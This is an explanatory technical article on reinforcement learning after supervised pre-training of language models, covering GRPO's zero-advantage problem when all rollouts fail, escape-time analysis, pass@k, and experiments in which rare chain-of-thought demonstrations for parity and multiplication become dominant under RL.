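# Reinforcement learning after supervised pre-training: when it brings out latent abilities and when it cannot start

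## How reinforcement learning follows supervised training, and what it needs to start

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. First the model learns to predict text that people or other models have already written. Then reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on scores for its own output instead of on examples to copy. The model writes answers to problems with checkable solutions, a program marks each answer, and an update makes the answers that passed more probable. This stage is often short, but it can make a model far more accurate at mathematics or programming, and the answers often grow longer during training. In other cases it has no effect. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model never solved the task, so the algorithm had no successful answers to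 reinforce.

### Prediction first, then guess and check

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Next-token prediction trains it to give high probability to the token that did come next. For a prompt x followed by a text y₁, y₂, …, the loss is

−Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where π stands for the model's probabilities (RL researchers call π the policy). Pre-training applies this loss to a very large and mixed body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies it to a smaller set of worked answers. Mid-training applies it to selected data, for instance a corpus heavy in mathematics, between pre-training and RL. The borders are loose, and Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, simply count SFT as part of the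 first stage. Along the way developers save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can later resume. The checkpoint at which RL begins is the base model, whether or not it has been through SFT.

Tsilivis and colleagues describe the RL stage as guess-and-check. For each problem, the model generates one or more complete answers, called rollouts. A checker compares the final answer with a stored one, or runs a submitted program against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer passes. A rollout may also contain a chain of thought, the intermediate steps the model writes before its final answer. The checker ignores those steps, but the update changes the probability of the whole text, so a way of working that often leads to a right answer also becomes more common.

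A model's success rate can depend on how its tokens are chosen. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so answers to the same prompt can vary, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to a first token that begins a guess, which is always wrong, and 40% to one that begins a worked solution, which is always right. Sampling gives the right answer 40% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. A model can therefore score zero on a test under greedy decoding and still succeed often during RL, which uses sampling.

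A latent capability is an ability like this one, which a model shows rarely or only under some conditions and which light training can make reliable. Coverage is how much probability the base model places on good answers, which is 40% in the example. RL can start from much smaller coverage, and worked solutions that are rare in the pre-training data can leave a trace that RL then amplifies.

### From a reward to a gradient

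Write p for the probability that a sampled answer to a given problem passes the check. RL on that problem means raising p, and policy-gradient methods do it by sampling outputs and making the better-rewarded ones more likely. The identity behind them, in the form that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give for a reward R of 0 or 1, is

∇p = E[(R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)].

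The expectation is over answers y sampled from the model, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more probable. The baseline b leaves the expectation unchanged as long as it does not depend on y, because probabilities sum to one and the average of ∇ log π is therefore zero. With b = 0, each right answer contributes a term that raises its probability, and wrong answers contribute nothing. With b between 0 and 1, each wrong answer also contributes a term that lowers its probability. A well-chosen b makes the estimate less noisy.

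Older practice trained a second network, about as large as the model, to supply the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with something cheaper, in a method named group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem GRPO samples a group of G rollouts and scores each one against the others:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

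Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and it weights every token in that rollout. The full objective also limits how much one update can change a token's probability. A penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

In Verma's worked example, four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If k of G rollouts pass, each passing rollout gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each failing one gets −√(k/(G − k)). A single success among sixteen gets about +3.87, while each of the fifteen failures gets about −0.26. GRPO therefore gives rare successes heavy weight. Mroueh's *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same in the limit of large groups.

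Now let all G rollouts fail. Every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator Rᵢ − mean is 0. If all of them pass, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and the numerators are again 0. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and the advantages stay at zero. Bay and Yearick put the same fact in a way that shows more of the mechanism. They prove that the update from one group, leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, equals

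σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G,

where s̄₊ is the average of ∇ log π over the right rollouts and s̄₋ the average over the wrong ones. The update points from wrong answers toward right ones, and its length is proportional to the group's disagreement. An all-fail group has σ = 0, and it has no right rollout from which anyone could compute s̄₊ in the first place.

### What can still move the model

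When the advantage is zero, the weights can still change because the KL penalty remains, as *Beyond Variance* (2026) notes, but the penalty only pulls the model back toward the reference copy. A format reward, such as a tenth of a point for putting the answer in the required place, can make scores differ within a group of wrong answers. The model then learns to write well-formed wrong answers. This can be useful preparation if the checker was rejecting right answers for their form, but the format reward carries no information about the mathematics.

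Other schemes change the advantages themselves. *CAST* (2026) describes a variant that gives all-wrong and all-correct groups fixed nonzero advantages, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) mentions another that computes them from the model's uncertainty at each token. In an all-wrong group, a negative advantage lowers the probability of the wrong answers just sampled. That probability shifts to other answers, but nothing in the rewards directs it to the right one, and usually far more of the other answers are wrong than right. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) reports a comparable result for a signal from a stronger teacher model. On problems where every rollout failed, the signal mostly suppressed what the student wrote and gave it no guidance toward a solution. The remedy was to add the teacher's own correct answers and train the student on them with SFT.

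Because a network uses the same parameters for every problem, progress on problems it can sometimes solve may also raise p on a problem it has never solved. However, an outcome reward cannot identify a solution to a problem from a set of failed attempts that do not contain it.

### How often a group is informative

A group is informative if it holds at least one success and at least one failure. For independent rollouts the chance of all passing is p^G and the chance of all failing is (1 − p)^G, which leaves

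1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For small p, the expression is close to Gp. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* that training stalls when Gp is far below 1 on most problems. At p = 0.001 and G = 16, about one group in 63 is informative, so the model writes roughly a thousand answers for each informative group. In this range, doubling G roughly doubles the chance that a group contains a success, but it also doubles the number of answers in the group, so the number of answers per success hardly changes.

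Uninformative groups are also common in ordinary training. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. That figure includes both problems the model always solves, which it no longer needs to learn, and problems it never solves. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked only at the failures and found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. This is what we would expect from the zero-gradient argument, but it would also appear if weaker models just fail more often.

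DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples other problems until the batch is full of mixed ones. This stops the batch from filling with zeros, but a problem with p near zero then almost never enters the batch.

### A weak signal means delay

Liao and colleagues point out that a finite group of rollouts can give a gradient estimate of zero even when the expected objective is not flat. Enough rollouts would solve this sampling problem, but the expected gradient is itself small when p is small. A toy model shows how much this slows training.

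Take a problem with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let a single number z, a logit, set the probability of the right one through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Then dp/dz = p(1 − p). The expected reward is p, so exact gradient ascent, with no sampling noise, moves z at the rate dz/dt = p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

dp/dt = (dp/dz)(dz/dt) = p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, this is nearly dp/dt = p², whose solution is 1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − t for a starting value p₀. The time p takes to escape small values is therefore about 1/p₀. Integrating exactly up to p = ½ gives 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀), which is 25 units of time from p₀ = 0.05 and 1,013 units from p₀ = 0.001. Progress is also very uneven. From p₀ = 0.001, p takes about 500 units just to reach 0.002, and the reward curve would look flat until then. If p₀ = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so p never rises.

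In the same model, SFT on the right answer is much faster than RL when p is small. Its loss is −log p, so z moves at the rate 1 − p, which stays near 1 for small p, and dp/dt = p(1 − p)². The escape time is then about 1 + ln(1/p₀), or about 8 units from p₀ = 0.001. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a similar gap for linear models. RL needs time at least proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the starting model, while SFT needs time at most proportional to ln(1/σ). For a binary reward and small p, σ² is nearly p, so the RL bound agrees with the toy result. They also trained small classifiers for which they could compute the gradient exactly. On inputs where the reward varied little, RL still failed to reach high reward in reasonable time, while SFT reached it quickly.

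The same team's results on language models suggest that a small amount of supervised training can be enough to prepare a model for RL. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, RL alone reached a mean training reward of 0.10, and SFT followed by RL reached 0.54. With only 40% of the usual SFT steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, training still reached 96% of the reward obtained with the full SFT phase. These models were the size of GPT-2, so the exact percentages may not hold for large ones.

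GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exponent. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive dp/dt proportional to p^(3/2)(1 − p)^(3/2) for a perfect checker, which gives an escape time of about 2/√p₀, or 63 units from 0.001. This much shorter time assumes a group big enough to contain successes. When Gp is far below 1, almost every informative group holds exactly one success, and the expected update in Bay and Yearick's formula is about p√(G − 1). The escape time then scales as 1/p₀ again, and GRPO shortens it only by a constant factor of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for G = 16.

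Rewards with more than two levels can slow learning further. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies a case with three answers, which have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Plain policy gradient first moved toward the second-best answer and took over 7,000 iterations to move away from it. The worst answer keeps the average reward low, so the second-best answer scores above average, and its probability grows faster than the best answer's because it starts out more common. This cannot happen with a 0-or-1 reward, because no wrong answer scores above the average.

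Rad and colleagues conclude that because p₀ = 0 is a fixed point, RL with checkable rewards cannot reliably take a model beyond what it could already produce. This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, their equation treats each problem separately, so it leaves out any learning that carries over from one problem to another. Second, a language model computes probabilities with a softmax, which never returns exactly zero, so every finite answer has some positive probability. A measured success rate of zero means that no success appeared in the samples drawn. A model with p = 10⁻⁹ needs a billion rollouts on average to produce its first success, so in practice training would never find one.

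### Measuring what the base model could already do

The usual way to look for rare successes is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. For one problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets that contain no correct answer. Each subset amounts to k independent draws from the model, so the average over all subsets has the right expected value, which is what makes the estimator unbiased. Putting c/n in place of p in the first formula gives a result that is too low on average. With one success in 20 samples and k = 10, the substitution gives 40% and the counting formula 50%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over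 its problems.

If c = 0, the estimate is zero for every k, but this does not prove that p is zero. When all n samples fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n, so after a thousand failures p could still be as high as 0.003. Under the toy model above, RL could start from that value, though it would be slow.

Comparing pass@k before and after RL separates two kinds of gain, sharpening and expansion. In sharpening, pass@1 rises but pass@k at large k barely changes. For example, if training raises p on a problem from 0.05 to 0.9, pass@1 rises from 5% to 90%, but pass@100 was already 99.4%. In expansion, both rise. If p goes from one in a million to 0.5, pass@100 rises from 0.01% to practically 100%. The distinction depends on how many samples one is willing to draw, and researchers disagree about how often RL goes beyond sharpening.

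The experiments on RL after supervised training therefore bear on two questions. The first is how much of the gain comes from making an ability already present in the base model reliable, and how much comes from building something the base model lacked. The second is when training cannot start, which depends on how small p can be before a realistic number of rollouts yields nothing, and on what can raise p when it is too small.

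## Parity of fifty bits: rare worked solutions become the usual answer

No one can count the worked solutions to one kind of problem in a large language model's training data, because the data are too vast and too mixed. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch on data they generated themselves. This let them choose how rare worked solutions were and observe the effect of RL.

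The task is to compute the parity of a string of d bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The parity is the product of the bits, which is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Every training text consists of the bits followed by a short or long answer. A short answer gives only the parity and then an end marker. A long answer gives the running products x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, ending with the parity. For the input −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, the short answer is +1 and the long one is −1, −1, −1, +1, +1. Both forms are always correct in the data, and the share of long answers is p_cot. In the main experiments d is 50, so a short answer has one token before the end marker and a long one has fifty.

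### Hard in one step, easy in fifty

Flipping any single bit flips the parity, so someone who knows only 49 of the 50 bits knows nothing about the answer. Likewise, a network that has learned to multiply thirty of the bits together still scores no better than guessing, so gradient descent has no signal that the network is getting closer.

Theory supports this, within limits. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) summarizes a 1998 result by Michael Kearns that algorithms learning from statistical queries (approximate averages over the data instead of individual examples) need exponentially many queries to learn parities. Researchers generally consider gradient training at finite precision no more powerful than such algorithms. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) contains a version for finite datasets, in which a polynomial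 number of slightly inexact gradients can leave the loss high. The same paper notes that a learner free to combine examples with one another can use faster methods, such as solving a system of linear equations. Kearns's bound also concerns a learner that must find out which bits matter, whereas here all fifty always do. For a fixed parity like this one, Tsilivis and colleagues rely on a 2025 hardness result by Itamar Shoshani and Ohad Shamir.

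The long form removes the difficulty because each new token is the previous token times one input bit, so the model only has to learn to multiply two numbers and do this fifty times. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) cites earlier work on recurrent networks in which breaking a task into subtasks this way reduced the number of examples needed to a polynomial.

The short form is hard to learn because of the number of examples it requires, not the size of the network. A shallow transformer can represent parity for any number of bits d by averaging the bits and passing the average through a small network that outputs the answer. With few enough bits, training finds a direct solution. At 11 and 12 bits, some models learned to give the right parity in a single token, though at 12 bits only one of three runs did so within 100,000 iterations. Tsilivis and colleagues compared the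 number of samples needed with and without RL for five values of d from 6 to 12, and the gap appeared to grow exponentially. This estimate is rough because it relies on five small values of d and only one successful run at the largest, but it agrees with the theory.

### What the model learns from the mixture

The pre-training runs used a four-layer GPT-2-style transformer, trained on 256 new sequences at each of 50,000 iterations, or 12.8 million in all. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of fifty bits, so memorizing the training sequences could not help on the test.

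With p_cot = 0.75, the model soon wrote long answers and got the parity right every time. With p_cot at 0.25, 0.1 or 0.05, greedy decoding still gave short answers at the end of training, and they were right about half the time. To find the boundary, the team trained models on 25 bits with p_cot values from 0 to 1, including several close to 0.33. Greedy accuracy jumped from chance to perfect at about 1/3.

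Sampling from the same models gave a different picture. Accuracy was (1 + p_cot)/2, which is 62.5% for p_cot = 0.25 and 52.5% for p_cot = 0.05. The lengths of the sampled answers account for this number. The models wrote a long answer with probability p_cot, and those were right. Otherwise they wrote a short answer, which was a coin flip. Together that makes

p_cot × 1 + (1 − p_cot) × ½ = (1 + p_cot)/2.

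The share of long answers in the model's output matches their share in the training data, which Tsilivis and colleagues call length calibration. This match comes from the next-token loss, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A model that cannot predict the parity can still lower its loss by reproducing how often long and short answers occur in the data.

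The ability was latent well before RL, since the base model wrote a complete and correct solution in a quarter of its samples at p_cot = 0.25.

### Where one third comes from

Greedy decoding switches to long answers before they make up half the data, because the model generates one token at a time instead of selecting one of the two forms outright. The first token already carries some information about the form.

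Write p for p_cot. A long answer always begins with x₁. A short answer begins with the parity, which a model unable to compute it must treat as random, so it equals x₁ half the time. The probability that the first token is x₁ is therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2,

which is more than one half for any p above zero. Greedy decoding always starts with x₁.

Next the model either stops or continues. Among texts whose answer starts with x₁, the long ones have weight p and the short ones (1 − p)/2. Dividing by the total gives

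P(continue) = 2p/(1 + p) and P(stop) = (1 − p)/(1 + p).

After writing x₁, the model is more likely to continue than to stop when 2p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/3. Below that threshold, greedy decoding stops after x₁ and so outputs the first bit as the parity of all fifty. At p = 0.25, the model continues with probability 0.4 and stops with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding always stops.

This argument does not depend on the transformer. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a general lemma for the first token. They consider all functions built from products of some of the bits, excluding only the product of all of them, and show that the best logistic prediction in this class is exactly the one above. Any well-fitted model that has not learned the full parity should therefore switch at the same place. This explains why the transformers and the much simpler model in the team's theorems give the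 same number.

### From chance to 100% in a few iterations

The team then took models pre-trained on 50 bits with p_cot = 0.25 for 20,000 iterations and switched to RL. They tried GRPO with four rollouts per input and no KL penalty, REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) with the average reward as its baseline, and STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). STaR samples answers, discards the wrong ones, fine-tunes the model on the rest by next-token prediction, and repeats. They also used two rewards, one based only on the final answer and one that requires every token of the chain to be right. A correct short answer passes under either.

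Greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost at once, and answer length rose from 1 to 50. Over the 20 RL iterations plotted, GRPO and REINFORCE used 64 samples per iteration, or 1,280 each, compared with 5.1 million sequences in pre-training. STaR needed 3,200 samples per iteration. Other runs showed the same pattern with two, four and eight layers, with wider models, and with Mistral's architecture in place of GPT-2's, although Mistral's was less stable in pre-training. Pre-training alone did not give consistent success in any of these configurations.

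Groups in which every rollout fails are rare here. With a 62.5% success rate, a group of four rollouts fails completely only 2% of the time, and 83% of groups contain both a success and a failure. A model that never wrote long answers would still pass half the time by guessing, but it could learn nothing from the reward because no pattern it can detect separates the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. The important quantity in this task is how often the model writes a correct chain, which the average reward barely reflects when p_cot is small.

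Pass@k on final answers is also uninformative here, because guessing alone gives a pass@8 of 99.6%. If one counts only complete, correct chains, 16 samples from the base model at p_cot = 0.25 include at least one 99% of the time. By that measure, the RL stage is sharpening what the base model can already do.

### Why the answers get longer

No reward in these main runs mentions length. The growth comes from which answers survive the check, and STaR shows this most simply.

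Suppose the model writes a long answer with probability p. All of those pass. Short answers have probability 1 − p, and half of them pass. The fraction of long answers among those that pass is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

Fine-tuning on the passing answers is next-token prediction on a new mixture whose share of long answers is p′. If the model is again calibrated, it now writes long answers with probability p′. The rule is easier to see in odds, the ratio of long answers to short ones:

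p′/(1 − p′) = 2 × p/(1 − p).

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, because the check removes half of the short answers and none of the long ones. If the share of long answers starts at p₀, it is p₀/(p₀ + (1 − p₀)2⁻ⁿ) after n rounds.

Greedy decoding switches when the share passes 1/3, or odds of 1 to 2. Each round doubles the odds. From p₀ = 0.25, the odds start at 1 to 3 and reach 2 to 3 after one round, a share of 0.4. From p₀ = 0.01, they start at 1 to 99 and have to grow by a factor of 49.5, which takes six rounds, since five doublings give 32 and six give 64.

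| Rounds of STaR, from p₀ = 0.01 | Share of long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy of greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 51.9% | 50% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 13.9% | 57.0% | 50% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 39.3% | 69.6% | 100% |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. Someone who followed only the last column would see nothing for five rounds and then a sudden new ability, even though the share of long answers grows steadily throughout.

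GRPO uses the same difference, because it moves the model away from wrong answers and toward right ones. At p = 0.25, 40% of the right answers are long and all of the wrong ones are short, so on average each update raises the probability of long answers and lowers that of short ones.

The factor of two is specific to parity. If long answers pass with probability a and short ones with probability b, then by the same calculation each round multiplies the odds of a long answer by a/b. On tasks where a guess almost never succeeds, such as the multiplication problems Tsilivis and colleagues also tried, b is close to zero and one round can make nearly all answers long. If a and b are equal, RL should leave answer length unchanged, and if short answers pass more often, it should make answers shorter.

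A more common explanation for the growth in answer length is that hard problems need more computation than a transformer can do in one step, and a chain of thought supplies it. Tsilivis and colleagues accept this for some problems but note that it does not explain how training makes the chain longer. It also does not fit parity, which a shallow transformer could in principle answer in one token. Long answers become more common here because the model could learn to write them correctly from the examples it had.

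### The two theorems

The derivation assumed that the model fits each new mixture well and stays calibrated. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with a separate linear predictor for each output position. The first predictor receives only the input bits. Later ones also receive the tokens written so far and the products of the latest token with each input bit. One of those products is always the correct next step of the chain, so a linear predictor can learn it. At the second position, an additional predictor determines whether to stop.

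Theorem 1, on pre-training, assumes at least two bits, p_cot between 0 and 3/4, and stochastic gradient descent on the next-token loss with a penalty on large weights. After a number of iterations polynomial in d, 1/p_cot and 1/ε, training produces, with high probability, a model that on every input writes the correct long answer with probability p_cot and the correct short one with probability (1 − p_cot)/2, both up to an error of order ε. Greedy decoding outputs x₁ and stops if p_cot < 1/3, and otherwise writes the whole correct chain. The allowed error shrinks to zero as p_cot approaches 1/3, because stopping and continuing become almost equally likely. The team thinks this is why transformers were hard to train close to the threshold.

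Theorem 2 covers RL, under narrower conditions than the experiments. It applies to the model from Theorem 1 with p_cot < 1/3, trained with STaR using the reward that checks the whole chain. After n rounds, the probability of a long answer follows the doubling rule, up to an error that can also double each round. After on the order of log((1 − p_cot)/p_cot) rounds, greedy decoding produces the full correct chain for every input. Because the errors can double along with the odds, pre-training must be more precise when long answers are rarer, with ε at most a constant times p_cot/(1 − p_cot). The proof also leaves a margin for these errors, which raises the number of rounds for p_cot = 0.01 from six to seven.

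The number of rounds almost never limits learning. Even if only one text in 2⁵⁰ had a long answer, about 49 rounds would be enough in theory. But the model would need about 2⁵⁰ training texts to see one such answer, and would later have to generate about as many to produce one. The theorem therefore gives efficient learning only when long demonstrations are not exponentially rare. If their share falls no faster than some fixed power of 1/d, the total number of training steps is polynomial in d.

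The polynomial bounds show how the number of iterations grows, but their actual values are far too large to describe the experiments. For most positions this number scales as d⁹/ε⁶, and for d = 50 the factor d⁹ alone is larger than the number of possible inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues call the bounds very pessimistic, partly because the proof restarts the model from zero in every round, while in practice training continues from the last one. The simplified model also fails at short answers for a different reason than the transformer. Its first predictor is linear in the bits, so it could not compute their product after any amount of training, whereas the transformer could with enough examples. The theorems therefore assume that short answers are hard and establish how RL then selects long ones.

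### Starting too early, and rewarding wrong chains

The success of RL depended on how long the model had been pre-trained. Tsilivis and colleagues started GRPO after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 pre-training iterations at p_cot = 0.25 and found that starting too early could lengthen the answers without making them correct. When demonstrations were rarer, the model needed more pre-training. At p_cot = 0.1, all three algorithms worked at most sampling temperatures when started after 20,000 iterations, by which point the model had seen about 512,000 long demonstrations. At p_cot = 0.05, none worked reliably after 20,000 iterations (about 256,000 long demonstrations), but success became more likely after 50,000 (about 640,000). These results fit the idea that the model must first see enough long demonstrations to write such solutions accurately, though the runs did not vary that number on its own.

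A long chain gives the right answer reliably only if its steps are very accurate. Suppose each of fifty steps independently has probability η of giving the running product the wrong sign. Two such errors cancel, so the final answer is right with probability (1 + (1 − 2η)⁵⁰)/2. This is 68% when steps are 99% accurate, but 50.3%, hardly better than a guess, when they are 95% accurate. A half-trained model may therefore get most steps right and still be rewarded hardly more often than if it guessed. The 68% case could also produce the early failure. Long answers then pass 1.36 times as often as short ones, so selection makes them more common, but it does not directly make the steps more accurate.

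STaR was also unstable with the final-answer reward and a high sampling temperature. Temperature controls how random sampling is. At 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and above 1 it picks improbable tokens more often. The team tried 0.75, 1.0 and 1.5, and attributed the instability to the sparse reward and STaR's lack of negative rewards. High temperature causes more errors in the chains, but about half of the badly broken ones still end in the right parity. STaR then trains on these as if they were good solutions, and never trains against the broken chains that end in the wrong parity. GRPO and REINFORCE do make those less likely, and a reward for the whole chain would reject both kinds.

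### Shortcuts and length penalties

Real data contain solutions that skip steps, so Tsilivis and colleagues added a third form to the mixture. It gives only every other running product (x₁, x₁x₂x₃, x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, and so on). Each step multiplies in two new bits, which is harder to learn than multiplying in one but far easier than multiplying all the bits at once.

With 15 bits and a 10% share each for full and partial chains, sampled accuracy stayed near 50% until the model learned the full chains, when it jumped to 55%. It later rose to 60% when the model learned the partial ones. Starting RL after 5,000 iterations produced an accurate model that wrote almost only full chains. Starting after 50,000 produced perfect accuracy with a mix of full and partial chains, which made the answers shorter on average. RL reinforced whatever reliable method the model had at the time, so an early start left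 it writing the longer chains.

A length penalty sharpened the difference between the early and late checkpoints. The team subtracted 0.4 times the answer's length, as a fraction of d, from the reward. With this penalty, the model became both accurate and brief when RL started from the late checkpoint, but RL failed from the early one. The team's explanation is that the early model had not yet learned the partial chains, so it had no shorter method to fall back on. The size of the rewards also helps explain the failure. A correct full chain earns 0.6 under the penalty and a one-token guess earns 0.47 on average, so the full chain's advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.13.

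Partial chains can also remove the need for RL. When 10% of the data had full chains and 35% had partial chains, greedy decoding reached the right answer during pre-training alone, even though the share of full chains was far below one third.

### Errors in the demonstrations

The team also tested two kinds of wrong demonstrations. In the first, they flipped only the last token of each answer, with probability 0.1 or 0.2. Sampled accuracy after pre-training fell as expected. At p_cot = 0.25 and 20% flips, for example, the formula gives 57.5% instead of 62.5%. The 1/3 threshold should not change, because the first two tokens of a long answer are still correct, and it did not change in the runs. RL worked about as well as it did without the flips.

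In the other, every step of the chain could go wrong, and each error carried over into all later steps. At an error rate of 10% per step, the pre-trained model's answers showed no visible correlation with the parity. RL could still produce a model that generalized, for some combinations of algorithm and temperature, with moderately more samples.

The doubling argument does not predict this result. If a model reproduces the 10% error rate at each of fifty steps, its long answers are right 50.001% of the time, so a final-answer check gives them practically no advantage over guesses. Checking the whole chain would be even worse for long answers, passing only about one in 200 of them but half of the short ones. Perhaps the correct token was still the model's most probable one at each step, so any training that shifted probability toward its top choices would remove errors from the chain. Tsilivis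 and colleagues leave the explanation open. The result does show that a model can have a usable procedure even when its success rate is at chance, so near-zero correlation with the right answer does not prove that RL will fail.

### Are the solutions already in the data?

All the results above assume that the pre-training data contain correct worked solutions to the same task that RL later rewards. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this a natural way to view text from the internet, even for the hardest tasks. The assumption is weaker than the one in earlier proofs that next-token prediction can learn any efficiently computable function, which required a chain of thought in every example rather than in a small share of them.

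The experiments show less clearly than the theorem how small the share of worked solutions can be. The lowest nonzero share tested on parity was 5%, and at that level RL was unreliable after five million training sequences. A type of solution that appears once in a million web pages is a very different case. The demonstrations were also unusually uniform, since every full chain multiplied the bits in the same order and notation. People solve a mathematics problem in many ways, and a model has to learn what these have in common before the examples can reinforce one another. The researchers list different targets for pre-training and RL as a question for later work.

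The premise that longer answers are more accurate also fails in some language models. *Re²* (2026) reports that among 128 answers sampled per problem, the shorter ones were typically more likely to be right, perhaps because a bad start leads to a long and usually unsuccessful attempt at recovery. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answer of two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters became shorter during RL. Some early answers had run out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, so brevity may have helped answers pass. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose answers became much shorter when it was trained on one dataset, but longer when a second dataset was added. It attributes this to the selection effect derived above, in which length follows whichever answers are more likely to earn the reward, and to a separate bias in some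 loss formulas. These cases show that RL does not always lengthen answers, which is compatible with the a/b rule because the rule allows length to change in either direction.

Easy problems, like demonstrations, can supply a first success. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study a simplified transformer that must follow a chain of links to its end. They prove that rewarding only the final answer can teach it to work step by step, by amplifying a minimal competence present at the start. But the training set must include enough easy problems, which begin only a few links from the end. Without them, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training.

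Another parity task shows what happens when neither source is available. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the model must produce a whole sequence of parities, most over three bits and the rest over two, and it earns a reward only if the sequence is valid. If supervised training has not taught it the individual parities, its chance of sampling a valid sequence shrinks exponentially with the sequence's length. Ordinary RL after supervised training then fails, even though each parity is simple, because the model samples almost no valid sequences to reward.

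## Multiplication and school mathematics: the same recipe on harder tasks

Parity is an unusual test for RL because a guess is right half the time and a shallow transformer could in principle answer in one step. In most mathematics, a guess is almost always wrong, and the answer takes a series of steps that a model may be unable to combine into one. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on multiplication, again training models from scratch. They then moved to school mathematics, using Llama language models that Meta had already pre-trained.

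### A multiplication as training text

The multiplication models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters. They learned to multiply two numbers of 4, 5 or 7 digits from 808,000 examples per task. A share p_cot of the examples showed the full working, and the rest gave only the answer. The team's example, with two misprints corrected, is 2365 × 4347. Every number appears with its digits reversed, and some have zeros added to reach a fixed width.

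| Step | Ordinary notation | In the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 2365 × 7 | 16,555 | 5 5 5 6 1 |
| 2365 × 40 | 94,600 | 0 0 6 4 9 0 |
| Sum so far | 111,155 | 5 5 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 2365 × 300 | 709,500 | 0 0 5 9 0 7 0 |
| Sum so far | 820,655 | 5 5 6 0 2 8 0 |
| 2365 × 4000 | 9,460,000 | 0 0 0 0 6 4 9 0 |
| Answer | 10,280,655 | 5 5 6 0 8 2 0 1 |

Reversal helps because carries pass from lower digits to higher ones, so a model that writes the units first has already written the digits that determine each carry. In the long form, a row of hash signs separates the working from the answer. In the short form, the hash signs and the answer directly follow the problem. The long form takes 59 tokens for 4-digit numbers, 89 for 5-digit and 167 for 7-digit, while the short form takes 13, 15 and 19.

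The parity models never saw the same batch twice, but these models went through their examples 15 times for 4-digit multiplication and 50 times for 5- and 7-digit multiplication. The team tested them on 1,000 pairs of numbers that were not in the training set.

### Near zero when greedy, one in four when sampled

The models soon multiplied correctly when every example included the working. When p_cot was small, greedy accuracy stayed close to 0% throughout pre-training. But in some of these runs, sampling accuracy suddenly jumped to about p_cot, so a model trained with p_cot = 0.25 got about a quarter of its sampled answers right.

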